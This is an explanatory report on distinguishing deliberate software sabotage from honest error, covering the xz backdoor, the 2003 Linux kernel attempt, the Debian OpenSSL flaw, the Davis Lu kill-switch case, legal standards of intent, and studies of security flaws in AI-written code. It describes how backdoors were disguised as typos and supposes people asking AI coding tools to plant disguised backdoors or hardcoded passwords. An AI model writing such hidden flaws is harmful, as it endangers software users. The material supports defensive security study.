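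The compiled library also showed signs of malice. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had two OpenAI models summarize the differences between compiled copies of the xz library from before and after the attack, then judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 judged them malicious whichever model had written the summaries. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged them malicious when it used GPT-5's summaries but benign when it used its own. The xz backdoor was famous by 2025, so the models may have recognized it from their training data. One success is also little evidence of how often they would mistake an honest programmer's changes for sabotage.

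### Changes with an innocent explanation

The earliest doubtful change was Jia Tan's 2021 contribution to a different project, libarchive, a library for reading archive files. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, notes that the change did more than described. It added text to an error message, but it also replaced a function that filtered out control characters with one that did not. In the mailing-list discussion that followed Freund's report, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2024) called this "pretty minor" but, now that the backdoor was known, "a bit suspicious". Libarchive's developers reversed the change.

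In June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen submitted a performance improvement to xz. It used a standard Linux mechanism to choose the fastest version of a calculation for the computer the program was running on. Collin reworked the code and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later relied on this mechanism to take control. Cox says the change could have been an innocent optimization by itself, and Przymus and Durieux still consider it unclear whether it was genuine. Jansen's later behavior is more incriminating than his code, because he vanished after the contribution and returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the compromised version.

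Two weeks after merging Jansen's change, Jia Tan disabled the new feature in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs to find bugs. Jia Tan's stated reason was that the feature conflicted with a tool for detecting memory errors. Disabling it made automated testing less likely to expose the later attack, but Cox thinks the change may well have been innocuous on its own. Developers do have to make such exceptions. Collin's review describes an instruction in the xz code that exempts certain functions from the same memory checks. He calls it "obviously scary", but the code needed it, and he had first added it himself.

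The last of these changes concerned Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of it. When someone builds xz, a small test program checks whether the system supports Landlock. Two days after releasing version 5.6.0, Jia Tan submitted a supposed fix for this test. It contained a stray period that made the test program invalid, so the test always failed in one of the project's two build systems, which then left the protection out. Loganaden Velvindron (2024), in the same mailing-list thread as Ormandy, traced the error to Jia Tan and found that it had shipped in version 5.6.1. The day before, Collin had removed the period with a note calling the check "sabotaged".

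### If only the Landlock error had come to light

If Freund had never looked into his slow logins and someone had found only the period, it would almost certainly have been taken for a typo. The old test did assume too much, and Collin says he and Jia Tan had discussed the need to fix it. Cox notes that Collin is recorded as the change's committer, so Collin had probably overlooked the period too.

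Jia Tan made many other mistakes. Collin's review lists quoting errors in the build configuration, a copy-and-paste error that broke the detection of a compiler, a misspelled check and a bug number with a missing digit. He treats these as ordinary errors and had corrected many of them at the time. A reviewer checking this history for sabotage would have seen a productive colleague who was a little careless with details.

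The error gave some grounds for suspicion. It silently reduced security, and a developer who tested the fix on a recent Linux system should have noticed that it didn't work, though honest developers also skip tests. Even in hindsight, there is no obvious motive. Landlock protected the xz command, while the backdoor was in the library, and Cox could not tell what the sabotage was meant to prepare for.

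Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of the backdoor's discovery. Suppose that one in a thousand errors like this is deliberate, and that the details of this one are three times more likely if someone planted it than if it was an accident. The likelihood ratio is then three, and the probability of sabotage is about 0.3%. Suppose instead that the same person had shipped a backdoor two days before, and that this alone raises the probability of sabotage to 50%. The same ratio of three then raises it to 75%. Nearly all of the difference comes from what else the author did, since the period is no more incriminating than before.

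So Collin is probably right that it was sabotage, though an attacker who was hurrying and often made typos could also have made this one by accident. Blaming an AI tool would have helped little, because people already accept that anyone can mistype a character. That excuse would have been more useful for the libarchive change, where Jia Tan could have said that the tool replaced the function without being asked.

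According to Przymus and Durieux, the developers of one build tool considered making such checks stricter, and those of another began adding syntax checks for these small test programs. Either measure would work against both deliberate errors and honest typos.

### Innocent changes under suspicion

Once people knew what Jia Tan had done, they reread everything the account had touched, and some of what they found suspicious was innocent. For example, Jia Tan had shortened the project's instructions for reporting security problems, which looked like an attempt to discourage reports. Collin says he had already asked for similar documents to be simplified and that the change seemed reasonable. People also worried about two large, complicated changes to the decompression code, but Collin had requested them and judged them good after checking them mathematically and by experiment.

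Collin also came under suspicion. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored it a few days later. Shortly before the discovery, he had sent the Linux kernel a set of patches that named both of them as maintainers of its xz code. Another developer sensibly asked for extra scrutiny of these patches, but Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm.

Nearly 700 commits across all versions of the code carry Jia Tan's name, and Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits. Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and published the results in May 2024. He marked most of them "OK", often with a complaint about style. He could judge them because he remembered the conversations behind many of the changes. An outsider would have had only the code and a short description, and would probably have had to leave more of the commits in doubt.

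### Whether behavior alone gives a saboteur away

Some researchers have asked whether Jia Tan's behavior could have raised the alarm before anyone found malicious code. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) compared xz with 19 similar projects, looking for relative newcomers who had merged their own pull requests without review. Of 1,996 people who had submitted pull requests, four matched the final criteria, including Jia Tan. The other three turned out to be legitimate. One was a long-standing contributor with a new account, and another worked for a large American technology company and had met the previous maintainer in person.

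Three false matches among almost two thousand people is a low rate, about 0.15%, but saboteurs are presumably much rarer. If one contributor in 10,000 were a saboteur and the search caught every one, it would flag about 15 honest people for each saboteur. Nealon also built the criteria from descriptions of the xz case, so their matching Jia Tan is not independent evidence that they work. The search may be a reasonable way to choose whose code deserves another look, the only use Nealon recommends.

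Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for changes in Jia Tan's behavior over time. On average, Jia Tan changed almost three times as many lines per file as Collin, with the biggest changes around the time of the attack. The researchers also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length, punctuation and mood. The messages separated best into two groups, which the researchers took as a possible sign that two people shared the account. This is weak evidence, because the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and one person can write cheerfully one month and irritably another.

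### Who was behind the account

Every commit includes a time and time zone taken from the computer that made it. In April 2024, the Linux developer Alejandro Colomar analyzed these for Jia Tan's commits in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. He counted 676 commits in the time zone that covers China and Singapore and 14 in zones two or three hours ahead of Greenwich. He guessed that Jia Tan made the 14 during visits to an intelligence agency, probably Israel's, and thought two large ones from February 2024 were likely preparation for the attack.

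Those two were the decompression changes that Collin had requested. He had committed them in Jia Tan's name by agreement, and he lives in Finland, which uses the same two time zones. Joey Hess (2024), another participant in the discussion, pointed out that many of the 14 commits listed Collin as the committer. Colomar had also found four commits that Jia Tan had entered with a time zone two hours ahead of Greenwich. Two days after his first message, Colomar called these a "red herring", because Jia Tan had copied them from Collin along with their dates. Vegard Nossum described the oddities as "normal boring maintainer edits".

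Jacob Bachmeyer (2024) ignored the time zones, which are easy to fake, and looked only at when the commits were made. About 85% fell within the five hours after noon, Greenwich time. Bachmeyer saw this as the routine of an office that stopped work at five, but office hours that matched the commits would place it in the mid-Atlantic or the far east of South America, which he thought unlikely. In the time zone that Jia Tan claimed, the same five hours run from eight in the evening to one in the morning, which are normal hours for a volunteer with a day job or for someone pretending to be one.

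The malicious commits came at unusual times of day for Jia Tan. Securelist suggests that someone else may have used the account, its owner may have been in a hurry, or a team may have shared it. Welsh and colleagues found that Jia Tan had occasionally submitted harmless code at odd hours too.

Jia Tan may even have begun as an honest contributor. Securelist includes this among three hypotheses, alongside a lone attacker with several identities and a small team. Under this hypothesis, a group manipulated a genuine maintainer in early 2024, and the earlier complaints from Kumar and Ens were a coincidence. This seems the least likely of the three, given how well those complaints served Jia Tan. But the proof of intent covers only what the account did in early 2024, and the evidence for a plan dating back to 2021 is much more circumstantial. BTW Media similarly cautions that the public timeline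 does not prove that all the identities belonged to one person or organization.

The Australian newspaper The Nightly reports that a Chinese citizen, whom it describes as the son of a senior government official, claimed responsibility for the backdoor in an online chat. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and people sometimes claim crimes they did not commit. Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the case last updated in July 2026, writes that the operator "has never been identified" and may never be.

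## How investigators and courts have told sabotage from error

Few suspicious flaws come with as much evidence as the xz backdoor did. After the Snowden leaks of 2013 revealed a US government program for undermining encryption, security researchers reexamined older flaws for signs of tampering. Schneier (2013), in *Defending Against Crypto Backdoors*, judged that an attempt on the Linux kernel in 2003 was probably deliberate and that the flaw in Debian's version of OpenSSL probably was not. He could not tell in other cases, such as a Microsoft encryption key labeled "_NSAKEY", which he wrote "looks like a smoking gun, but honestly, we don't know".

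### A missing character in the Linux kernel

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept the master copy of their source code in a system called BitKeeper. Some refused to use it because it was proprietary, so an automated process copied every change into a second repository, which ran on CVS. On November 5, a routine check found that someone had altered a file in the CVS copy by hand.

In *BK2CVS problem* (2003), Larry McVoy, whose company ran the copying process, told the kernel mailing list that the three latest entries for the file lacked the reference number that the process adds to every genuine change. The log listed David Miller, a well-known kernel developer, as their author, but he denied making them. McVoy considered the matter an annoyance and "not a big deal" until another developer asked to see the changed lines.

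The change added two lines that looked like a routine check for an invalid request. Because one character was missing, they gave full control of the computer to any program that made the request in a particular way. *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks* (Poulsen, 2003) quotes a security consultant, Ryan Russell, who called the change "indistinguishable from an accidental bug". McVoy told Poulsen that the change took expert knowledge, because whoever wrote it had to find settings that the kernel would accept together but that programs do not normally combine.

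One way to test the innocent explanation is to correct the supposed slip and see whether the resulting code makes sense. In this case, the corrected code makes little sense. Chad Kitching, another developer on the mailing list, noticed that the next line would have overwritten the result of the check, so even a correctly typed version would have achieved nothing. Russell probably overstated how innocent the change looked, although programmers do sometimes write useless code.

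The way the change got in was much stronger evidence. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) calls the change a definite attempt to insert a backdoor, because nobody had approved it, the master copy did not contain it, and someone had apparently broken into the CVS server. A reader of the blog suggested that a tired developer with access might have skipped approval and made a typing error. That is hard to reconcile with Miller's name on the entries, or with nobody coming forward when McVoy asked who was responsible.

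The evidence showed that someone had meant harm, but nobody has identified the culprit. Developers also disagreed about how close the attempt came to succeeding. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said the change could not have reached a release because the people who merged changes did not use the CVS copy. Poulsen thought a developer might have unknowingly built on the altered file and submitted the result to Torvalds. The master copy would then have recorded an honest person as the backdoor's author.

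### The emails behind the Debian flaw

The Debian flaw did far more damage than the 2003 attempt, but it was an innocent mistake with an unusually well-documented history. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) traces it to April 2006, when a user reported that a debugging tool produced warnings about OpenSSL's random-number generator. Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, found the two lines of code responsible for the warnings. On May 1 he asked OpenSSL's mailing list whether he could remove them, and admitted he had "no idea what effect this really has". Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied that he was in favor of removing them if it helped with debugging.

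Roeckx removed both lines. One was harmless to remove, but the other fed the generator almost all of its unpredictable data. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that affected computers could generate only 32,767 different login keys of a given type and size, so an attacker could try them all. The flaw lasted from September 2006 until May 13, 2008, when Debian published a security advisory. The advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), attributed the problem to an incorrect change by Debian itself.

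The change was prompted by a user's complaint, so Roeckx had not invented the reason for it. He also publicly identified the exact lines to the people most likely to know what the code did, months before the flaw took effect. A saboteur might ask such a question to get an expert's approval as cover, but would run a serious risk of getting a correct answer. The emails are therefore much more likely to come from an honest developer, though they don't rule out sabotage.

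Princeton CITP's *The Debian OpenSSL Bug* also concludes that the flaw was an engineering error, partly because Roeckx later became Secretary of the Debian Project, which suggested that he was a real and trustworthy person. Readers objected that an infiltrator would seek promotion too, and Jia Tan's rise at xz has since made this objection look stronger. Another reader offered better evidence that Roeckx was a real person. Debian developers sign one another's encryption keys when they meet, so anyone who had signed both his old and new keys must have met him at least twice, years apart. Another reader had seen the same warnings a few years earlier while working with the same code, so the problem Roeckx was trying to solve was real.

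Roeckx may still have been careless. Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, said Roeckx should have submitted the change to OpenSSL for review. One LWN reader accused him of gross negligence, but still supposed that he "meant well". Cox blames the process more than the person, since Roeckx knew he was not an expert, asked the experts and got bad advice.

If the emails had not survived, investigators would have found only that someone had removed a line that the security of thousands of servers depended on, which would have looked much worse. Although a saboteur may prefer a project to keep few records, an honest programmer who makes a terrible mistake has good reason to want a full history.

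### Heartbleed and "goto fail"

Two flaws that came to light in 2014, shortly after the Snowden leaks, aroused suspicion simply because they were useful to spies. One was Heartbleed, the memory error in OpenSSL. In *Heartbleed Coder*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, nk497 notes that many people suspected security services. The project's logs showed that Robin Seggelmann, a German developer, had written the code and submitted it on New Year's Eve 2011. He told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that he had been fixing bugs and adding features, and had forgotten to check a length.

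Seggelmann's denial is worth little by itself, because a saboteur would say the same. His account is somewhat more credible because a reviewer also overlooked the missing check, which shows how easy it was to miss. But the main reason to believe him is that there was no evidence against him beyond the flaw itself, and forgetting to check a length is among the most common mistakes in C.

The other flaw was the duplicated line in Apple's certificate-checking code, called "goto fail" after the words on that line. The blogger John Gruber pointed out that it first shipped in September 2012, a month before the date that leaked slides gave for Apple's inclusion in PRISM, a US surveillance program. The timing is weak evidence of sabotage, because Apple released flaws in many months and people looked for a connection only after finding this one.

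Apple published the source code but not the record of who had changed it, so outsiders could not investigate the line as they did Heartbleed. Nobody has substantiated or disproved the suspicion of sabotage in either case, and it would be unreasonable to ask programmers to prove that every serious bug was unintentional.

### Poor engineering at Huawei

Inferring intent from a single flaw is even harder when a company's products are full of them. Britain has officially documented such a case at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Security-cleared staff there examine the equipment Huawei sells for British networks. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs the board that supervises the work, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair.

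The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* covers 2019, when the centre's staff completed 42 product evaluations. They found memory errors that anyone on the network could reach, weak encryption, default passwords and many other basic vulnerabilities. Huawei's programmers were breaking the company's own rules for secure coding. When Huawei fixed critical vulnerabilities in one group of products, it introduced another major flaw, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code entirely.

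The NCSC attributed the defects in Huawei's code to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, even though people expected to find sabotage there more than anywhere else. The HCSEC Oversight Board had reported the same view a year earlier, according to DW, and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted it in the company's defense. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with fixing specific problems but found no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

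The NCSC's judgment is plausible. The defects were widespread and basic, and "a range of actors" could exploit them, which would not suit a state that wanted private access. However, a judgment about the defects as a whole does not show that each one was accidental. A planted memory error would have looked like the others, and a state that knew about the accidental ones might not have needed to plant any.

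Better records would have made individual flaws easier to judge. The NCSC expects a manufacturer to be able to trace each finished program back to its source code and to the people who wrote it. By the end of 2019, the staff had confirmed for only eight product builds that the programs running in British networks matched the source code they had inspected.

All of this happened before AI coding tools were in common use. Even without AI, poorly managed programmers can produce enough accidental vulnerabilities to hide a deliberate one.

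### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A criminal court has to reach a verdict, while security analysts can leave a case undecided. The law also recognizes degrees of fault between a planted flaw and a blameless accident. Broadly, people cause harm *intentionally* if they mean to, *recklessly* if they knowingly take a serious risk of it without a good reason, and *negligently* if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed.

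Suppose three developers submit the same AI-generated login code, which contains a built-in password. The first asked the AI to include the password so they could break in later. The second noticed it and realized it was dangerous, but submitted the code anyway to meet a deadline. The third never read the code. The software is equally insecure in all three cases, but the first developer acted intentionally, the second recklessly, and the third probably negligently.

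The main US law on computer damage is section 1030 of the federal criminal code. It applies to "protected" computers, which, as Weiner (2025), in *Former Eaton developer convicted for "kill switch" code activated upon his termination*, explains, include government computers and any involved in interstate or foreign commerce. In practice that takes in almost every computer connected to the internet. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or of a system, and it contains three damage offenses:

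| What the person did | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|
| Knowingly sent a program, code or command that caused damage without authorization | Intentional |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage | Reckless |
| Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused damage and loss | None required |

Only the first offense fits a contributor who submits a flaw through a project's normal process. The other two require unauthorized access, and a contributor whose change a maintainer accepted has arguably accessed nothing without permission, unless they later use the flaw to break in. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contributor meant to cause damage. If nobody had used the flaw yet, prosecutors would also have to argue that its presence impaired the system's integrity, or charge an attempt.

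In the United States, a developer who persuades a jury that they knowingly took a foolish risk with AI-generated code has admitted recklessness, but recklessness is not enough for the first offense. The AI excuse is therefore more useful to a defendant there than it might appear. English law is stricter. Since 2008, it has been a crime to recklessly impair a computer while knowing that the act is unauthorized.

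US courts treat "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge, so a developer cannot always avoid liability by choosing not to look at the code. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Someone who skips reading AI-generated code because they are busy, and who assumes it is fine, does not meet that test. Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge of the flaw, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer wanted the damage. Civil claims may require less proof, because some forms of liability do not depend on intent.

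### How prosecutors proved Davis Lu's intent

In March 2025 a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Davis Lu, a former software developer at the industrial company Eaton, of intentionally damaging protected computers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*, he had worked there since 2007 and began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access.

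Some of Lu's code crashed servers by repeatedly starting new tasks without ending the old ones. Programmers also make this mistake by accident, so Lu could have called it a bug if investigators had found nothing else. But he had also deleted his colleagues' profile files and written a "kill switch" that would lock every user out of the network if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated on September 9, 2019, and affected thousands of users around the world.

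Davis Lu's kill switch would have been hard to explain as a mistake under any name, and the name he chose, which was short for a question about whether his account was enabled, made it harder. He named another piece of code "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction". His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly, and he deleted encrypted data on the day he had to hand in his laptop.

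Many of these facts have innocent explanations on their own. System administrators look up how to delete files, programmers give code silly names, and most people who lose responsibilities at work do not retaliate. But the facts together left little room for doubt, because deliberate sabotage explained all of them. This is the prosecution's account, which the jury accepted.

The US Department of Justice's two summaries differ on what set off the switch. In March, the department said it was Lu's termination. *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, published in August when a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, said it was the company placing him on leave. The later version fits better because, according to both summaries, he was employed until October. In both versions, the switch depended on the state of his account.

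Blaming an AI tool would not have helped Lu much. A tool might produce the endless tasks by accident, but it would be very unlikely to make a whole network depend on one employee's account unless someone asked it to. Blaming the tool also would not explain the searches or the deleted data. A more careful saboteur, who planted only the endless tasks and searched for nothing incriminating, would have been much harder to convict.

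### The Trojan horse defense

Defendants blamed software long before AI tools existed. In September 2001, a flood of traffic from a computer in Dorset, England, severely slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston in Texas. The computer belonged to Aaron Caffrey, a teenager who admitted being a member of a group called Allied Haxor Elite. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes his October 2003 trial as the first jury trial under Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

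Both sides agreed that the attack had come from Caffrey's computer. The prosecution argued that he had aimed at another chat room user and hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said that hackers had taken over his machine with a Trojan horse and used it to launch the attack and plant evidence against him. The Register (2003) reported that examiners found attack tools on the computer but no trace of a Trojan.

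Caffrey answered that the Trojan had deleted itself, and the prosecution replied that no such technology existed, according to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004). The reply was risky because programs can delete themselves and the jurors needed only a reasonable doubt. They acquitted him after three hours.

Other British defendants blamed Trojans that year, some with better evidence. In two cases, examiners did find Trojans on the defendants' computers, and the prosecutions for possessing illegal images collapsed. The defense is not always a trick, so prosecutors cannot simply dismiss it.

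The better answer to a claim that a Trojan was responsible is to test it. Examiners can search for malicious software and the traces it would have left, including records on other machines that it could not have erased. If they find any malware, they can check whether it could have carried out the act and whether it was running at the time. They can also reconstruct what the person at the keyboard was doing just before and after the act. Evidence that the defendant had a motive, researched the method or discussed it with someone is especially useful, because a Trojan would not normally explain it. Lu's searches are evidence of this kind.

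An accused programmer who blames an AI tool makes an argument similar to Caffrey's. Caffrey denied doing anything, while the programmer usually has to admit to choosing the tool and submitting what it wrote. But the programmer's story is more believable, because AI tools often make mistakes and few people have had a self-deleting Trojan on their computers. Caffrey's acquittal is only one case, and English juries do not give reasons, but it shows that a defendant who blames software can be acquitted even when investigators find no trace of it.

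### Defendants who blame an AI tool

No reported case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a defendant who blamed an AI tool for planted code, so nobody knows how a jury would respond to that excuse.

In court, the people who have blamed an AI tool for an error have mostly been lawyers whose filings cited cases the tool had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over such a filing. The judge accepted that ChatGPT had made up the cases and saw nothing inherently improper in using such a tool. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

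The comparison with planted code is imperfect, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and a judge can penalize them without a criminal trial. But the same approach would apply to code. A court could believe that an AI tool wrote a flaw and still ask what the programmer did after learning of it. Someone who reports the flaw promptly and hands over their records looks less like a saboteur than someone who resists the fix or deletes their conversations with the tool.

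### Evidence that carried weight

Investigators and courts relied mainly on five kinds of evidence from outside the flaw:

- The history of the change exposed the 2003 attempt on Linux and helped to clear Roeckx. It is of little use to outsiders when, as at Apple, they cannot see it.
- Access matters because a break-in almost rules out an honest mistake, although it may leave the culprit unknown. Legitimate access is consistent with both error and sabotage.
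- Communications include emails, searches and the names people give their code. What someone wrote before anyone found the flaw deserves more weight than a later denial.
- Benefit counted against Lu because the kill switch depended on his own account. The mere fact that a spy agency would have liked Heartbleed was not enough.
- Repetition can point either way. Several destructive acts by one aggrieved employee suggest intent, while the same basic mistakes across a whole company's products suggest poor engineering.

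## How often AI-written code contains security flaws

A programmer who blames an AI tool for a dangerous flaw is easier to believe if such tools often make that kind of mistake. Researchers' measurements of how often this happens range from about 2% to nearly 50%, mostly because the researchers count different things.

### From a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

Vibe Security Radar is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced into real software. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech started it in May 2025. "Vibe coding" means having an AI write software and releasing it with little or no reading. The radar works backwards from vulnerabilities that are already public:

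1. It loads security advisories from several public databases, including GitHub's.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. It checks the project's history to see which earlier commit introduced the lines that the fix changed.
4. It looks for an AI tool's signature on that earlier commit, such as a co-author line, a tool's email address or a standard phrase in the message. It ignores the bots that many projects use for routine chores.
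5. A language model studies the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the AI-labeled commit caused the vulnerability or merely touched the same file.

The code documentation for Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* describes a more thorough version of the last step, in which an AI agent can consult a project's history up to 50 times before it answers. The radar also tries to separate changes that a project has combined into a single record. Combining changes this way caused the confusion in the Snowflake case.

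None of these steps checks whether a flaw was deliberate. If a saboteur asked Claude Code for a disguised backdoor, or wrote one by hand in a commit that named Claude as co-author, the radar would list it as an AI error. The radar would leave out a planted flaw in a commit with no AI signature.

### The count up to March 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* puts the radar's counts at 6 vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. About 18 more from 2025 brought the total to 74 by March 20. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high in severity. By March 24, the Georgia Tech SSLab site listed 78.

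Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and GitHub Copilot for four, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave none. The difference in counts therefore doesn't mean that Claude Code is less careful.

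People were using AI tools much more, so the rise from 6 to 35 doesn't show that the tools were getting worse. By March, Claude Code appeared in over 4% of public commits on GitHub.

Any count based on published vulnerabilities depends on how hard people are looking for them. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organizations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The July figure was about five times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Even if AI-written code contained flaws at the same rate all year, such a count would probably have been higher in the summer than in the winter.

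Some published vulnerabilities do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US government's official database. They should have little effect on the radar's count, because the radar works by tracing real fixes, but they can inflate the total that people compare that count with.

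### Why the radar's authors call it a lower bound

The 74 cases were about 0.2% of the 43,849 advisories. Zhao told The Register not to read this as the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because the radar could not detect whether AI had played a part in the rest.

Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. He says its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but removed most of the traces that AI tools leave, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, he estimates that the true number is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software.

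This estimate is very rough. If AI wrote all 300 or so of OpenClaw's flaws, the radar found only about one in 15 of them, but it presumably finds a smaller share than average in a project whose developers stripped out the traces. On the other hand, the radar misses everything written with tools that never leave a trace, along with closed-source software and unpublished vulnerabilities.

Zhao also argues that better code can't explain the low count. If AI were responsible for only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities while Claude Code alone appears in 4% of commits, AI-written code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he does not find credible. His conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the radar had scanned by March 24 came with a fix, so the 78 cases were 0.7% of the about 11,000 advisories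 it could potentially trace. Many of those advisories must also concern code from before AI tools were common. And much of the new AI-written code is probably in small personal projects that nobody searches for vulnerabilities.

The project's documentation calls its numbers a "strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong. According to the documentation, an early screening step has a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases that pass it are wrong. The later investigation should remove most of these but may miss some. The signature can also mislead, as it did in the Snowflake case. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, likewise treats a label on a commit only as evidence that an AI agent took part.

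### Missing access checks and other common flaws

The flaws on the radar include command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own commands, and server-side request forgery, where a server fetches an address it should have refused. Many others are failures to check who is making a request. An application called MyTube let a stranger register as its administrator. OpenClaw's connection to one chat service recognized authorized users by their display names, which anyone can change. Its connection to another gave everyone access if the list of authorized users was left empty.

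Zhao calls a missing login check a design flaw. "When an agent builds something without authentication, that's not a typo," he told Georgia Tech. AI tools now build whole features and decide how the parts fit together, so they can leave out a protection that nobody thought to request.

OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the radar's confirmed cases, more than a quarter of the total, and for five of the ten newest entries as of March 24. The radar is therefore better evidence that AI tools make these mistakes than of how common each mistake is.

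*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by AI agents and identified 675 that concerned security. Even these introduced a few recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws, inefficient text-matching patterns and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

Zhao also says models tend to repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds one pattern can search for it across thousands of projects. Evidence that the same tool had made the same mistake elsewhere would help someone accused of sabotage.

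### Tests of current models

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has tested AI models repeatedly since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. Each function has both a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompts do not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code.

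Veracode wrote the requests for these tests, so it is clear that nobody asked for the flaws, which is not clear for flaws on the radar. The failures are therefore the closest available to a pure measure of accidental AI error, at least for these tasks.

The security failure rate of AI-written code barely changed in a year, from 45% across more than 100 models in Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) to 44% across 11 new models in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July. The rate fell to 38% across 18 models in October 2026, which Veracode (2026) described as the first meaningful gain since the series began.

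According to the announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol passed a record 73% of tasks, up from a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on the same 80-task benchmark in November 2025. One task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the best score has barely changed in a year. The average did improve, but Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that some of the improvement may come from adding stronger models to the list.

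The results vary enormously by kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code uses an outdated encryption method | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | User input can change a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | User input can run as code on a web page | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | User input reaches a log file unfiltered | 12% | 12.6% |

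Models do well where a standard safe method exists and badly where they have to follow user input through the program. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test. A test with only problems like the first two in the table would give a failure rate of about 15%, and a test with only problems like the other two would give about 85%.

Veracode's averages are also inconsistent. Vonk noticed that the October pass rates average 50.4% by kind of flaw and 52.9% by language, although the overall figure is 62%, and suggests that Veracode may have weighted the tasks differently. But if there were still five tasks for every combination of flaw and language, the categories would carry equal weight and all three averages should agree. Similarly, the July report gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models, but 56% for all models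 together. The breakdowns probably cover a different set of models from the headline figure. This makes it hard to say how much newer models have improved, though the lack of progress on log injection is clear enough.

Veracode's four categories don't include missing access checks, which are prominent on the radar, so a model could score 100% on Veracode's test and still build an administrator's page that anyone can open.

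Tests on older models gave similar rates. Pearce and colleagues, cited in *VibeGuard*, found that Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. In November 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 48% of the code from five models, including GPT-4, compiled but contained a bug that an automated checker flagged. These tests used different tasks and checkers, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

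### Lower rates in ordinary code

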